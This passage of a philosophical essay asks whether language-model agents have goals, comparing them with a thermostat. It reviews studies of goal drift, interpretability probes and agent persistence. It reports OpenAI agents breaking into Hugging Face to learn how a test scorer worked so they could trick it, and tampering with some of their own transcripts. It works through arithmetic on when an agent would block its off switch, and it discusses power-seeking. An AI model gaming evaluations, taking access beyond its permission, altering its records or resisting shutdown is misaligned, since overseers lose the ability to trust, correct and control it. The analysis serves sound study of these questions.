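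The clearest evidence comes from mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent indifferent to keys would have taken that route about half the time. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in matching mazes without the key, but the difference could be chance because there were only about a hundred pairs of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games that keys bring progress, and that the prompt did not fully suppress this association. Picking up the key may therefore be more like a habit than the pursuit of a second goal. Experimenters could test this by telling the model that keys are harmful, much as Adams and Dickinson made a food repulsive to their rats.

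### What could probes recover?

Arghal and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the model, as the representational account requires. They trained probes, which are small separate networks, to read information from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A probe took the activations and the coordinates of a square as input and predicted what was in that square.

The best probes were about 70% accurate overall. They found between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Their best single guess at the goal's position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. The model's activations therefore contained an approximate map of the grid, though the probes were worse at finding walls.

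This map might explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% would have been right on the decoded map. Someone who walks the wrong way because they are mistaken about where the station is still has the goal of reaching it. However, several moves can be optimal from the same square, so some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe having to choose a single square for the goal when the activations were less precise.

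Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activations recorded after the model had written out its reasoning, it got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the next move right only 42% of the time, but it did better on long sequences than it did after the reasoning, getting the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get five in a row about 0.1% of the time, but anyone who knew roughly where the goal was could do much better than that by guessing several steps in that direction. The result is therefore better evidence that the model represents the rough direction of the goal than that it has a detailed plan.

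It is also unclear whether the model uses the information where the probes found it, since probes can read information from activations that don't affect the model's choices. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a maze where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing activations in a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect.

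Even a perfect probe for the goal square would not show that the model represents reaching it as a goal. The model has to represent the square's location to interpret the map, whether or not its task is to go there. A probe would probably still find the square if the prompt told the model to avoid it. To show that the model represents reaching the square as its goal, experimenters would need to find something inside the model that differs between instructions to reach the square and instructions to avoid it, and show that altering it changes the model's route.

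### Holding on to a goal

Testing whether an agent keeps to its goal requires a longer test, with something that could draw it away from that goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent then received emails and news articles encouraging the other aim, but none directly ordered it to change its goal. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the assigned goal. An agent that invests 80% in them when left alone and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2.

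Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt merely stated the goal, all four drifted from it, by 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal and to ignore the other almost eliminated the drift. The messages that caused the most drift appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, for instance by saying that higher profits would help pension funds. Some of the drift may therefore have come from the agents pursuing a goal they learned in training.

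The agents did worse when they had to return to a goal after pursuing another. In a second experiment, they were prompted to make profits until the fund reached a certain size and then to cut emissions. After 16 quarters of pursuing profit, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which began with as many as 64 quarters of profit-seeking. In the hardest conditions, though, it failed to sell a few of the wrong stocks it already held.

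The length of the text did not seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with equally long filler, most of the drift disappeared. Replacing the agents' own past replies with nonsense made the agents more likely to fail later, apparently because they continued the pattern. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues treat it only as suggestive.

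A later study supports it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They measured drift from what an agent held at each moment:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{right} - B_{wrong}}{B_{total}}\right)$$

Here $B_{right}$ and $B_{wrong}$ are the amounts invested in stocks that serve the assigned goal and the competing one. The score is 0 if all the money is in the right stocks and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones. Unlike with the earlier score, an agent can recover fully from a lapse. Over 30 quarters, every newer model scored almost exactly 0.

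Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. The instruction was the same, but the record now contained 30 quarters of the earlier agent's lapses. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift. Versions that reasoned before answering did better, though some of them identified the right goal and still failed to follow it. Across all the experiments with stocks, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift.

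In the same study, after the models had spent 15 quarters maximising profit, Menon and colleagues rewrote the original instruction to call for low emissions, which is close to turning a thermostat's dial. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept seeking profit. For these two, the record of past actions mattered more than the instruction. A heating agent built on one of them might keep a room at 20 °C after someone changed "20" to "22" in its instruction, because its log was full of entries about 20.

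These experiments test whether it is useful to describe an agent as having the goal in its prompt, and Arike and colleagues explicitly adopt Dennett's intentional stance. The experiments can't show that an agent that drifts from that goal has no goal. For example, Menon and colleagues also ran a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first while critically ill patients died in the queue. An agent that started treating the sickest first would score as drifting, but it might be following a goal it acquired in training.

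### Long projects

By late 2026, agents could stay on a task for far longer. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) followed coding agents as they built browser games over several hours and around a thousand calls to the model. The program compressed the agent's record of its work several times during a run. On large projects, all of GPT-6.1 Sol's work in the last quarter of the run still served the assigned task, but 91.4% of it followed the plan the agent had made at the start. Most of the rest went into additions approved after the agent wrote the plan. A system with persistence and plasticity would be expected to keep its goal while changing its plan in this way, though nobody was trying to talk these agents out of their goal.

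Other tests show agents giving up too soon. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents for a set number of valid items, such as files from a code repository, and checked whether they continued until they had enough. In one kind of task, agents in a standard program never finished. When the surrounding program kept a list of the remaining work, they finished 25% to 50% of the time. The improvement came from the program, so the persistence was a property of the whole system, not of the model alone.

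Either result is hard to score without deciding what counts as keeping to the goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no accepted criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation. An agent that changes its priorities after receiving new intelligence may be serving its commander's intent or misreading it. A thermostat doesn't raise this problem because it doesn't interpret anyone's intent.

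### A thermostat as the control

Tests of language-model agents could use a thermostat as a baseline, much as drug trials usually include a placebo group. Its score would show how well a system can do with a goal in only a minimal sense, or with no goal.

A thermostat would do very well on Everitt and colleagues' measure. With a 5 kW heater, the dial at 20 °C and an outside temperature of -10 °C, the room only reaches 15 °C, but the heater can do no better. A heater switched on at random half the time would keep the room at 2.5 °C. If we use the room's temperature as the result, the thermostat scores (15 − 2.5)/(15 − 2.5), or 1, because it has no way to use less than its full ability.

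If someone cuts the wire between the thermostat and the heater, each part still works when tested separately, so the estimated ability is the same. But the room falls to −10 °C, and the score is (−10 − 2.5)/(15 − 2.5), or −1. The score is low because the parts are disconnected. A low score for a language model could likewise mean that its abilities are poorly connected, not that it isn't trying. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning for this problem and found that the models nearly always understood how the parts of a task fitted together.

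| Test | What a thermostat would do |
|---|---|
| Full use of ability | Score 1, even with a weak heater |
| Changes that preserve difficulty | Work equally well in a mirror-image house |
| A useless object nearby | Ignore a key, but respond to a lit match under its sensor |
| Emails urging another goal | Show no drift at all |
| A new instruction | Follow the dial at once |
| Reading the goal from inside | Reveal it in the dial, and change its behaviour if someone moves the dial |
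| Reading a plan from inside | Reveal whether the heater is on now, but no sequence of later actions |

The thermostat does better than at least some language models on most of these tests, but that doesn't make it more goal-directed. It never drifts, but this is unimpressive because emails can't affect it, whereas a language model has to read them to do its job. The thermostat would do much worse on the locked-door task, which requires a detour to fetch a key, or on any task where it had to notice that its usual action had stopped working.

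The lac operon would be a better control for inherited drift. Cells that stay switched on in low concentrations of TMG do so because of the history they inherited, as with the models that took over a drifting agent's record. History can override present conditions even in a system without a goal, so drift alone doesn't show that an agent had a goal to begin with.

### Does behaviour or the inside come first?

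Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't establish what an agent's goal is. An agent that is trying to reach the goal may fail because it has misread the maze. An agent may also behave well only because doing so serves some other goal for the time being. In either case, they think researchers have to look at the agent's inner states.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, worry about the opposite mistake. Researchers often look for a state inside a model that meets a list of conditions for being a belief, desire or intention, and conclude that the model has one. Friedman and Duede argue that several different states could meet the same conditions. For example, a barrister may act throughout a trial on the assumption that a client is innocent without believing it. We can tell that assumption from a belief by watching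 what the barrister does when the stakes or the setting change. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones can't distinguish the two, and it may be detecting what experts widely believe instead of what is true.

Friedman and Duede make the same point about intentions, using a model that plans to end a line of verse with one rhyme while another possible rhyme also affects what it writes. Williams took this as a sign that the model was not fully committed to its plan. But people often carry out a plan in a way that leaves a second one open, and nobody concludes that they have no intentions. Looking at one circuit doesn't settle which description fits the model. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, Friedman and Duede say that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

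One recommendation is to use severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. In a maze task, finding the goal square in a model's activations is not a severe test of whether the model wants to reach it, because a model with no such goal could pass. Moving the goal square and checking whether the model changes course is a more severe test, and adding useless keys is more severe still.

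Friedman and Duede don't reject research on models' insides, and Arghal and colleagues used behaviour for half of their study, so the two sides disagree mostly about emphasis. The example of a thermostat with a lit match under its sensor strip supports both sides. The thermostat's behaviour suggests that it no longer has the goal of warming the cold room, and we can discover that the strip is hot only by inspecting it. But we can use the strip's bend as evidence about the goal only because we know what the strip does when there is no match.

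The disagreement also comes partly from different accounts of what a goal is. If an agent must represent a goal to have it, behaviour can be strong evidence of a goal but is never enough by itself. If an agent only has to tend towards an outcome despite disturbance, a probe can at most help predict what it would do in untested conditions.

### Inferring a motive

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into giving them a pass, rather than trying to steal the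 answers.

The break-in alone was consistent with either motive, just as a cat crouching at a hole might want a mouse or a bird. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. The agents' most common written reason for joining in was to learn about the scorer, according to a summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and other resources they could share.

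Friedman and Duede caution that models' reports about themselves are often misleading, but other evidence supports the reports in this case. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for correct answers. The break-in also developed from earlier joint projects to deceive the scorer. Each agent's ultimate goal is harder to identify. It was plausibly to pass the test, but some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that could only help the others.

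Wijk and colleagues report several limits to their evidence. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the records, and agents had tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although all the tampering the investigators found was small in scale. The three investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also had no access to the main model involved, so they could not rerun it with the answers freely available to see whether it still targeted the scorer.

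## Should language models be said to have goals in this sense?

Two people who agree about everything the agents did in the Hugging Face break-in can still describe it differently. One may say that the agents had the goal of learning how the scorer worked, while the other says only that a program generated text and other programs carried out the commands in it. Both descriptions are accurate, so the choice between them depends on what readers will infer from each and whether those inferences are true.

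The room-heating agent, a language model with a thermometer, a heater and the instruction "Keep the room at 20 °C", meets most of the minimal conditions for having a goal. Someone who accepts this can still object to saying that it has a goal, because even a true statement can mislead if the word "goal" makes people expect desires, schemes or suffering.

### Reasons to use the word

Philosophers have mostly studied agency by starting with human intentional action. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that this makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency. A bacterium then seems to be just another thing without intentions, like a stone. If we start with the thermostat instead, we can say what each further system adds. The bacterium depends on the results of its own regulation, the rat connects an action with the value of its outcome, and a person can ask whether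 a goal is worth having.

A language-model agent is hard to place on this scale. It can discuss whether a room should be at 20 °C, but unlike the bacterium, it doesn't depend on the result. So there is probably more than one scale. That is a reason to be careful with phrases like "more goal-directed", but not a reason to use a different word for each kind of system.

Saying that an agent has goals also helps people predict what it will do, and even critics of anthropomorphic language accept this use. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, repeat Dennett's example of a chess program, whose next move is easier to predict if we say that it "wants" to protect its queen. They add that talking this way assumes nothing about what the program is really like.

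We also don't have to settle whether the agent is conscious before saying it has a goal. Freire and colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that they would by 2034 and 70% that they would by 2100. If "goal" implied consciousness, people might have to wait decades to find out whether the heating agent has one, and in the meantime they would still need a word for what it does when someone opens a window.

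### Going the whole hog

Some philosophers think this is far too cautious. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and goals in the full sense. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, which they think nobody should give up lightly. They then argue that these abilities are part of a network, so that something that answers questions has beliefs about the answers, something with beliefs and actions has desires, and so on up to a whole mind.

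Much of the book is about bad arguments against this view. One is the inference from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text". Cappelen and Dever compare this to saying that a hundred-dollar bill has no value because it is just dyed linen and cotton. Another is that mistakes are evidence that there is no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and cry over imaginary friends, and nobody doubts that they have minds.

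Cappelen and Dever also explain where ChatGPT's aims could come from. In their view, neither natural selection nor deliberate design accounts for them well, because ChatGPT has no ancestors and its designers don't choose its weights. But its training resembles natural selection in keeping what scores well and reducing what scores badly. They think it is unacceptably anthropocentric to accept that evolution can create aims but deny that training can.

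This argument doesn't show that ChatGPT has a goal. Its examples of things with aims include the heart, whose aim is to circulate blood, and an orange juicer, whose aim is to extract juice. Those aims are functions, and a thing can have a function without having a goal, as Butlin says of the picture-sorting program AlexNet. If training gives ChatGPT the aim of telling the truth in this sense, that aim is also a function, like the juicer's.

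The book later gives a better example. When ChatGPT is given a chess position and asked to choose whether to play to win or to lose, it can choose, give a reason, and play accordingly. A juicer can't do anything like this, and a thermostat can't choose its own target temperature. Cappelen and Dever's list of what Claude wants is weak evidence, because they got it by asking Claude. A model trained on human writing and then on helpful answers would probably produce such a list whether or not it was true.

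Cappelen and Dever also give great weight to the judgement of hundreds of millions of users, who talk to ChatGPT at length and find that it understands them. This judgement is less reliable than it seems because, as Freire and colleagues reply, people see minds very easily. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers described a film of moving triangles and circles as a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. In the 1960s, users credited the simple chatbot ELIZA with empathy. Cappelen and Dever say that this impression disappears quickly with ELIZA and lasts with current models. But it could last because current models imitate understanding better, so its persistence doesn't show that it is correct.

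### Cheap goals and borrowed blame

The opposite objection is that a minimal sense of "goal" is too broad to be informative. Thermostats have goals in this sense, so saying that an agent built on a language model has one tells us little. Some definitions even count any behaviour at all as the pursuit of a goal. But a word that applies widely can still be informative if what it describes varies in amount or kind, just as it is useful to know how much each thing on a kitchen table weighs even though everything on it has a weight.

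A bigger problem is that readers take "goal" to imply desire. Even grammar may encourage this. Freire and colleagues observe that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker who means something. Even when the writer means the same thing by "goal", "the agent's goal is 20 °C" is likely to suggest desire more strongly than "the thermostat's goal is 20 °C", because people have conversations with language models but not with thermostats.

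Applying the word "goal" to language models might also let their makers and users avoid blame. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagines a program that monitors people's mental health. When its information is ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and urges the user to seek help. This choice makes sense because the designers wanted people to seek help, and we couldn't make sense of it from the workings of the software alone. If the program fails, responsibility may lie with the designers or with a doctor who thought it suitable for that patient.

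Popa allows that such a program has a kind of agency. It can pursue goals and even set some of its own, but these are sub-goals that serve what people designed it for. So Popa concludes that moral responsibility stays with people. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some independence towards goals that remain grounded in human design and use.

Whose goal it was originally is a separate question from who is to blame, though. A dog has its own goals, but its owner is still responsible if it bites the postman. The owner's responsibility partly depends on the dog's goals, since someone who keeps a dog that chases strangers ought to put up a fence. Denying that an agent has a goal could help its maker, who might say that nobody could have expected a text generator to keep looking for a way in. A company that describes its product as pursuing outcomes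 by whatever means it finds has admitted that the product needs safeguards.

### From thermostats to power

The most serious danger is in what people infer about safety. In its crudest form, the inference goes like this:

1. A language-model agent has a goal, in the sense in which a thermostat has one.
2. Things with goals seek power or resist being switched off.
3. So the agent will seek power or resist being switched off.

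The argument uses "goal" in two senses. In the thermostat's sense, the second premise is false, because a thermostat doesn't resist being switched off. In some richer sense, the second premise may be true, but it doesn't follow from the first premise that the agent has a goal in that sense.

Careful writers don't base the case for catastrophic AI risk on the minimal sense of "goal" that applies to thermostats. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual case, which begins with the claim that any superhuman AI system is likely to be "goal-directed". She lists as reasons that such behaviour is valuable, that training may produce it by accident, and that some arguments about coherence imply that slightly goal-directed systems will become more so. She doesn't list feedback as a reason. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes a related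 argument, in which a very intelligent system turns against people because its goal is slightly wrong, and that argument explicitly assumes long-term plans. But a reader who has just accepted that thermostats have goals could easily read "goal-directed" in the minimal sense when they meet the first claim in the usual case.

For the second premise to be true, the heating agent must be able to resist being switched off so that it can keep the room warm. This requires it to model the consequences of its actions, at least well enough to predict that the room will get cold after someone switches it off. It also has to find a new way to act, since turning the heater up or down won't protect it. And it has to look far enough ahead, because protecting itself has a drawback now and a benefit only later.

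A little arithmetic shows how much the horizon matters. Suppose the agent counts the hours in which the room is comfortable. Blocking its off switch would take two hours, during which the room would be cold. If it doesn't block the switch, there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off for good when those two hours are up. For an agent that counts the next $H$ hours, blocking the switch gives more comfortable hours on average only if

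$$H - 2 > 2 + 0.9\,(H - 2)$$

which is true when $H$ is more than 22. An agent that looks 12 hours ahead expects 10 comfortable hours if it blocks the switch and 11 if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch alone. One that looks a week ahead expects 166 hours against about 151. Both want the same temperature.

The thermostat meets none of the three requirements. Its strip responds to the present temperature and contains no information about what the temperature would be if someone unplugged the system. It can only open or close a contact. Even an integral controller, which adds up past errors, doesn't predict future ones. The lac repressor also meets none of the requirements. It doesn't predict the cell's future, it can't release a different set of genes when the usual ones fail to help, and its state depends on whether an inducer is bound to it now. Bacteria do acquire new ways to survive,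 but by mutation and selection over generations.

### Ngo's richer notion

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had this gap in mind when he proposed a more demanding notion of goals in 2020. He wanted to know when an AI system would seek influence as a means to something else. The formal theory of utility couldn't tell him, since it can describe any behaviour. He thought that Dennett's intentional stance works only if we already know roughly which goals a system is likely to have, which we do for animals and people but not for a huge neural network. He found more promise in a third proposal, that an optimiser searches for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents, but he doubted that anyone could say what a human brain explicitly represents.

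Ngo instead listed six abilities. A highly goal-directed system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. It considers many possible plans, including long ones. It chooses between them by the value of their outcomes. It takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future. It works as a unified whole to carry out the plan it chooses. It changes the plan when circumstances change. Each ability is a matter of degree. A calculator probably has none of them, while a satellite navigator has a little of the third ability because it reroutes drivers around congestion.

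Ngo also distinguished what people select a system to do from what the system itself aims at. Insects can build complex societies without understanding them, because evolution gave them the right instincts. Similarly, a program could make a fortune on the stock market without having wealth as its goal. This is close to the difference between a function and a goal, but Ngo requires much more than a thermostat has before he counts a goal as a system's own.

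Even a system with all six abilities might not seek power, because that also depends on its goal. Ngo's example is an agent whose goal is to remain subordinate to people. People might also give power to a system that doesn't seek it. We can therefore use his list to judge when the argument from goals to power-seeking is worth considering, but not to identify which systems are dangerous.

### What current agents have

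Ngo thought that intelligence alone would not bring these six abilities. He could imagine language models that answered questions no human could answer but had none of the six. He also expected economic pressure to build systems that have them, because such systems are more useful. That part of his forecast looks right, since companies now run agents on tasks that take days.

Current agents can model the consequences of their actions in at least some settings. The heating agent can use its log to do this, and coding agents predict which change will fix a fault and then test it. Richens and colleagues' theorem gives a general reason to expect such models in agents that do well at many multi-step goals. Agents can also find new means, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

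The evidence about long horizons is weaker. An agent that works for days doesn't necessarily choose its actions for results that are days away, just as a thermostat can run for twenty years while responding only to the current temperature. Some agents do write plans and follow them for hours, and several of those in the Hugging Face incident risked their own tasks for information that could help only others. This is some evidence that they look past the next reward, but not that they have an aim that outlasts the task.

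With these distinctions, we can state the worry without using the word "goal":

1. Some language-model agents predict what their actions will lead to, find means that nobody gave them, and choose some actions for the sake of later results.
2. For many of the results they might work towards, more resources, more access or more running time would make success likelier.
3. An agent that can work this out will sometimes act on it, unless its training, its instructions or its surroundings prevent it.
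4. So some language-model agents will sometimes try to get more resources, access or running time.

This version doesn't mention thermostats, because nothing about thermostats supports it. Each premise is something that researchers can test.

The second and third premises are easy to confuse. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* uses the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's distinction between the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals and the further claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. Money would be useful to almost everyone, but plenty of people don't spend their lives getting more. Similarly, an agent might not notice that blocking its switch would help it achieve its goal, or its training might have made it unwilling to block the switch.

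Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful, but shows that it is less informative than it sounds because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing the agent's final goals. If a heating agent only wants a warm room this evening, controlling the boiler gives it more power than controlling the household's bank account, but the bank account may give it more if it wants warm rooms for thirty years. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, since that much power would serve almost any goal.

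Like "goal", "power" can change its meaning partway through an argument. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a leading theorem defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent that orders a spare heater gains power in this sense without taking any from others. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents disempowering humanity, and the philosopher Adam Bales has argued that many kinds of disempowerment would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents took access that belonged to someone else, which is more worrying than ordering a spare heater but still far from a loss of human control.

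### Does a cold room harm the agent?

People can make the same mistake about moral status. They may reason that if the heating agent has a goal, opening a window harms the agent, because it frustrates that goal and frustrating someone's goals is usually bad for them. The same reasoning would imply that a draught is bad for a thermostat, which hardly anyone believes.

Having interests requires more than having a minimal goal. *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, states in a note that growing may in a sense be good for a plant without the plant having wellbeing. They therefore argue from desires rather than from goals in the thermostat's sense. They argue that language agents plausibly have desires, and that on leading theories of wellbeing it is good for a creature to get what it desires. For example, one of the simulated residents of Smallville had the written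 goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans, much as a person with that desire would. They also argue that wellbeing doesn't require consciousness.

Whether this keeps thermostats out depends on the theory of desire. One theory they consider is the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. McCarthy's thermostat, with its belief that the room is too cold, fits that description. To exclude it, a supporter of the theory has to deny that the thermostat has beliefs, so the exclusion depends almost entirely on the theory of belief.

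Other philosophers set a stricter requirement for desire itself. The AI & Humanity Lab's *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* begins with someone who has a compulsion to count lamp posts and doesn't seem better off for each one counted. Because of such cases, many theorists say that only satisfying genuine desires contributes to welfare. If genuine desires need a connection to conscious experience, a system without consciousness has none. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks that if fulfilled desires are good for those who have them, some individuals without any capacity for consciousness are welfare subjects. But he thinks that earlier arguments for this conclusion used too simple a version of this theory of welfare. In *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025), he adds that autonomy could give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. A system doesn't meet any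 of these conditions merely by holding a temperature steady.

Cappelen and Dever argue directly from goals to wellbeing. They say that ChatGPT wants to answer questions, and that deleting it, training it on misinformation or asking it hopelessly vague questions would make its "life" go less well. They answer the objection that its trainers gave it these goals by saying that parents give children many of theirs. They also consider the objection that the wellbeing of billions of copies of a model could then outweigh humanity's. They reply that a model's wellbeing might have a low upper limit, in which case almost no change in it could justify even moderate harm to a person.

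Their reply about children is good, because where a goal came from doesn't settle whose it is. But they can reach their conclusion so quickly only because they have already argued that ChatGPT has a complete mind. Without that premise, an unanswered question is no worse for ChatGPT than an open window is for a thermostat.

The philosopher Rosa Cao's slogan is that "meaning requires the possibility of things mattering", from the talk *Does anything matter to an LLM?* at the workshop *The Linguistic and Cognitive Capacities of LLMs* (2024). A theory of what an internal state means has to allow for success and failure, and Cao thinks the success or failure must be the system's own. If nothing matters to a language model, the instruction "Keep the room at 20 °C" means nothing to it, even though it means something to the householder. On this view, we can't establish that a model represents a goal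 without also settling whether anything can matter to it. Defenders of teleosemantics could answer that selection or training already supplies a standard of success, without anyone caring.

In *Desire homuncularism*, a 2025 talk at the same lab, the philosopher Steve Petersen develops Dennett's late suggestion that real minds consist of parts that themselves care about things in simpler ways. Petersen compares a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation still aims at profit after it replaces an employee, but a club's aims come from what its members want, so they change when the members do. Success is also easier to fake in a corporation, where someone can alter the numbers in a spreadsheet, than in a club, where one would have to fool each member. A thermostat has a thin goal like the corporation's, and a lit match held near it can fake success. Petersen thinks the same may be true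 of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, and of language models.

Petersen thinks that real caring matters for safety as well as ethics, because a system that is indifferent to its goal should be easier to shut down. This seems doubtful, since the agent in the off-switch example only compares 166 hours with 151 and would block the switch whether or not it cared about either number. Similarly, AlphaGo blocks its opponent's best moves without caring about winning. Real caring may well be necessary for moral status, then, but not for danger. Treating the two as one question could lead someone to assume that a system without feelings is safe, or to infer feelings from dangerous behavior.

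### Better ways of saying it

As a remedy, the forum post *Not a Goal. A Goal-like behavior* proposes saying that a model shows "goal-like", "deception-like" or "reasoning-like" behaviour. The post objects that reports about AI often imply more than anyone has shown, and cites a 2025 Anthropic article that could lead readers to believe that Claude was plotting to avoid being decommissioned. With the suffix, the article would describe the same outputs without implying that Claude was plotting.

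A commenter asked when the suffix can be dropped, since nobody says that a bomb showed explosion-like behaviour or that a computer made something like a calculation. The post's author suggested dropping it once someone has proved that the system has either the capacity the plain word implies or a lasting hidden store of information that it can retrieve and change. Another commenter thought the leading models already pass both tests. The author disagreed, but admitted that the boundary was "intentionally fuzzy and hard to exceed".

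The suffix in "goal-like" indicates that something may be missing, but not what. A thermostat, a base model continuing a story about a thief, and an agent that searches for passwords all show goal-like behaviour. According to the post, goals and goal-like behaviour have nearly identical effects, and safety measures must target those effects. If so, the suffix makes no difference to an engineer deciding how to contain the agent. It is more useful in a newspaper, where readers' most likely mistake is to imagine the model as a person.

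Specifying which sense of "goal" is meant is more informative. Freire and colleagues recommend descriptions specific to a capacity. For the heating agent, one might write that it corrects for disturbances to the room's temperature, that it acts on a written target, and that nobody has tested whether it keeps to that target after someone deletes the instruction. This wording is clumsy, and headline writers will shorten it to "AI has goals", but a writer only has to specify the sense once if it stays the same throughout.

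A graded scale, such as the score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed, removes the need for a yes-or-no answer. Rajcic and Søgaard raise objections to it, and a single number also combines properties that matter separately in the arguments about power and welfare. For example, Everitt and colleagues mention a test of human persistence in which people try to make words from sets of letters, some of which can't make any word. A person who gave up after ten minutes would score below a thermostat, which would never stop, even though only the person could wonder whether the puzzle has a solution. A profile such as Ngo's, with separate ratings for planning, scale, flexibility and other properties, loses less information.

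*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a continuum from simple dynamical systems through organisms to language models and robots. It proposes experimental tests, based on intervention, to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". It also argues that these distinctions bear on when to call a system an agent and who should be held responsible for what it does.

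Storing a target and stabilising it are worth testing separately, because a thermostat stores its target in the dial but doesn't protect it from an accidental knock. To test whether the heating agent stabilises its target, an experimenter could secretly change the temperature in the instruction without changing the log. If the agent noticed the mismatch and asked the householder which temperature was right, it would be checking its target, which a thermostat can't do. If it changed the instruction back without asking, it would be protecting its target against the people who are supposed to set it.
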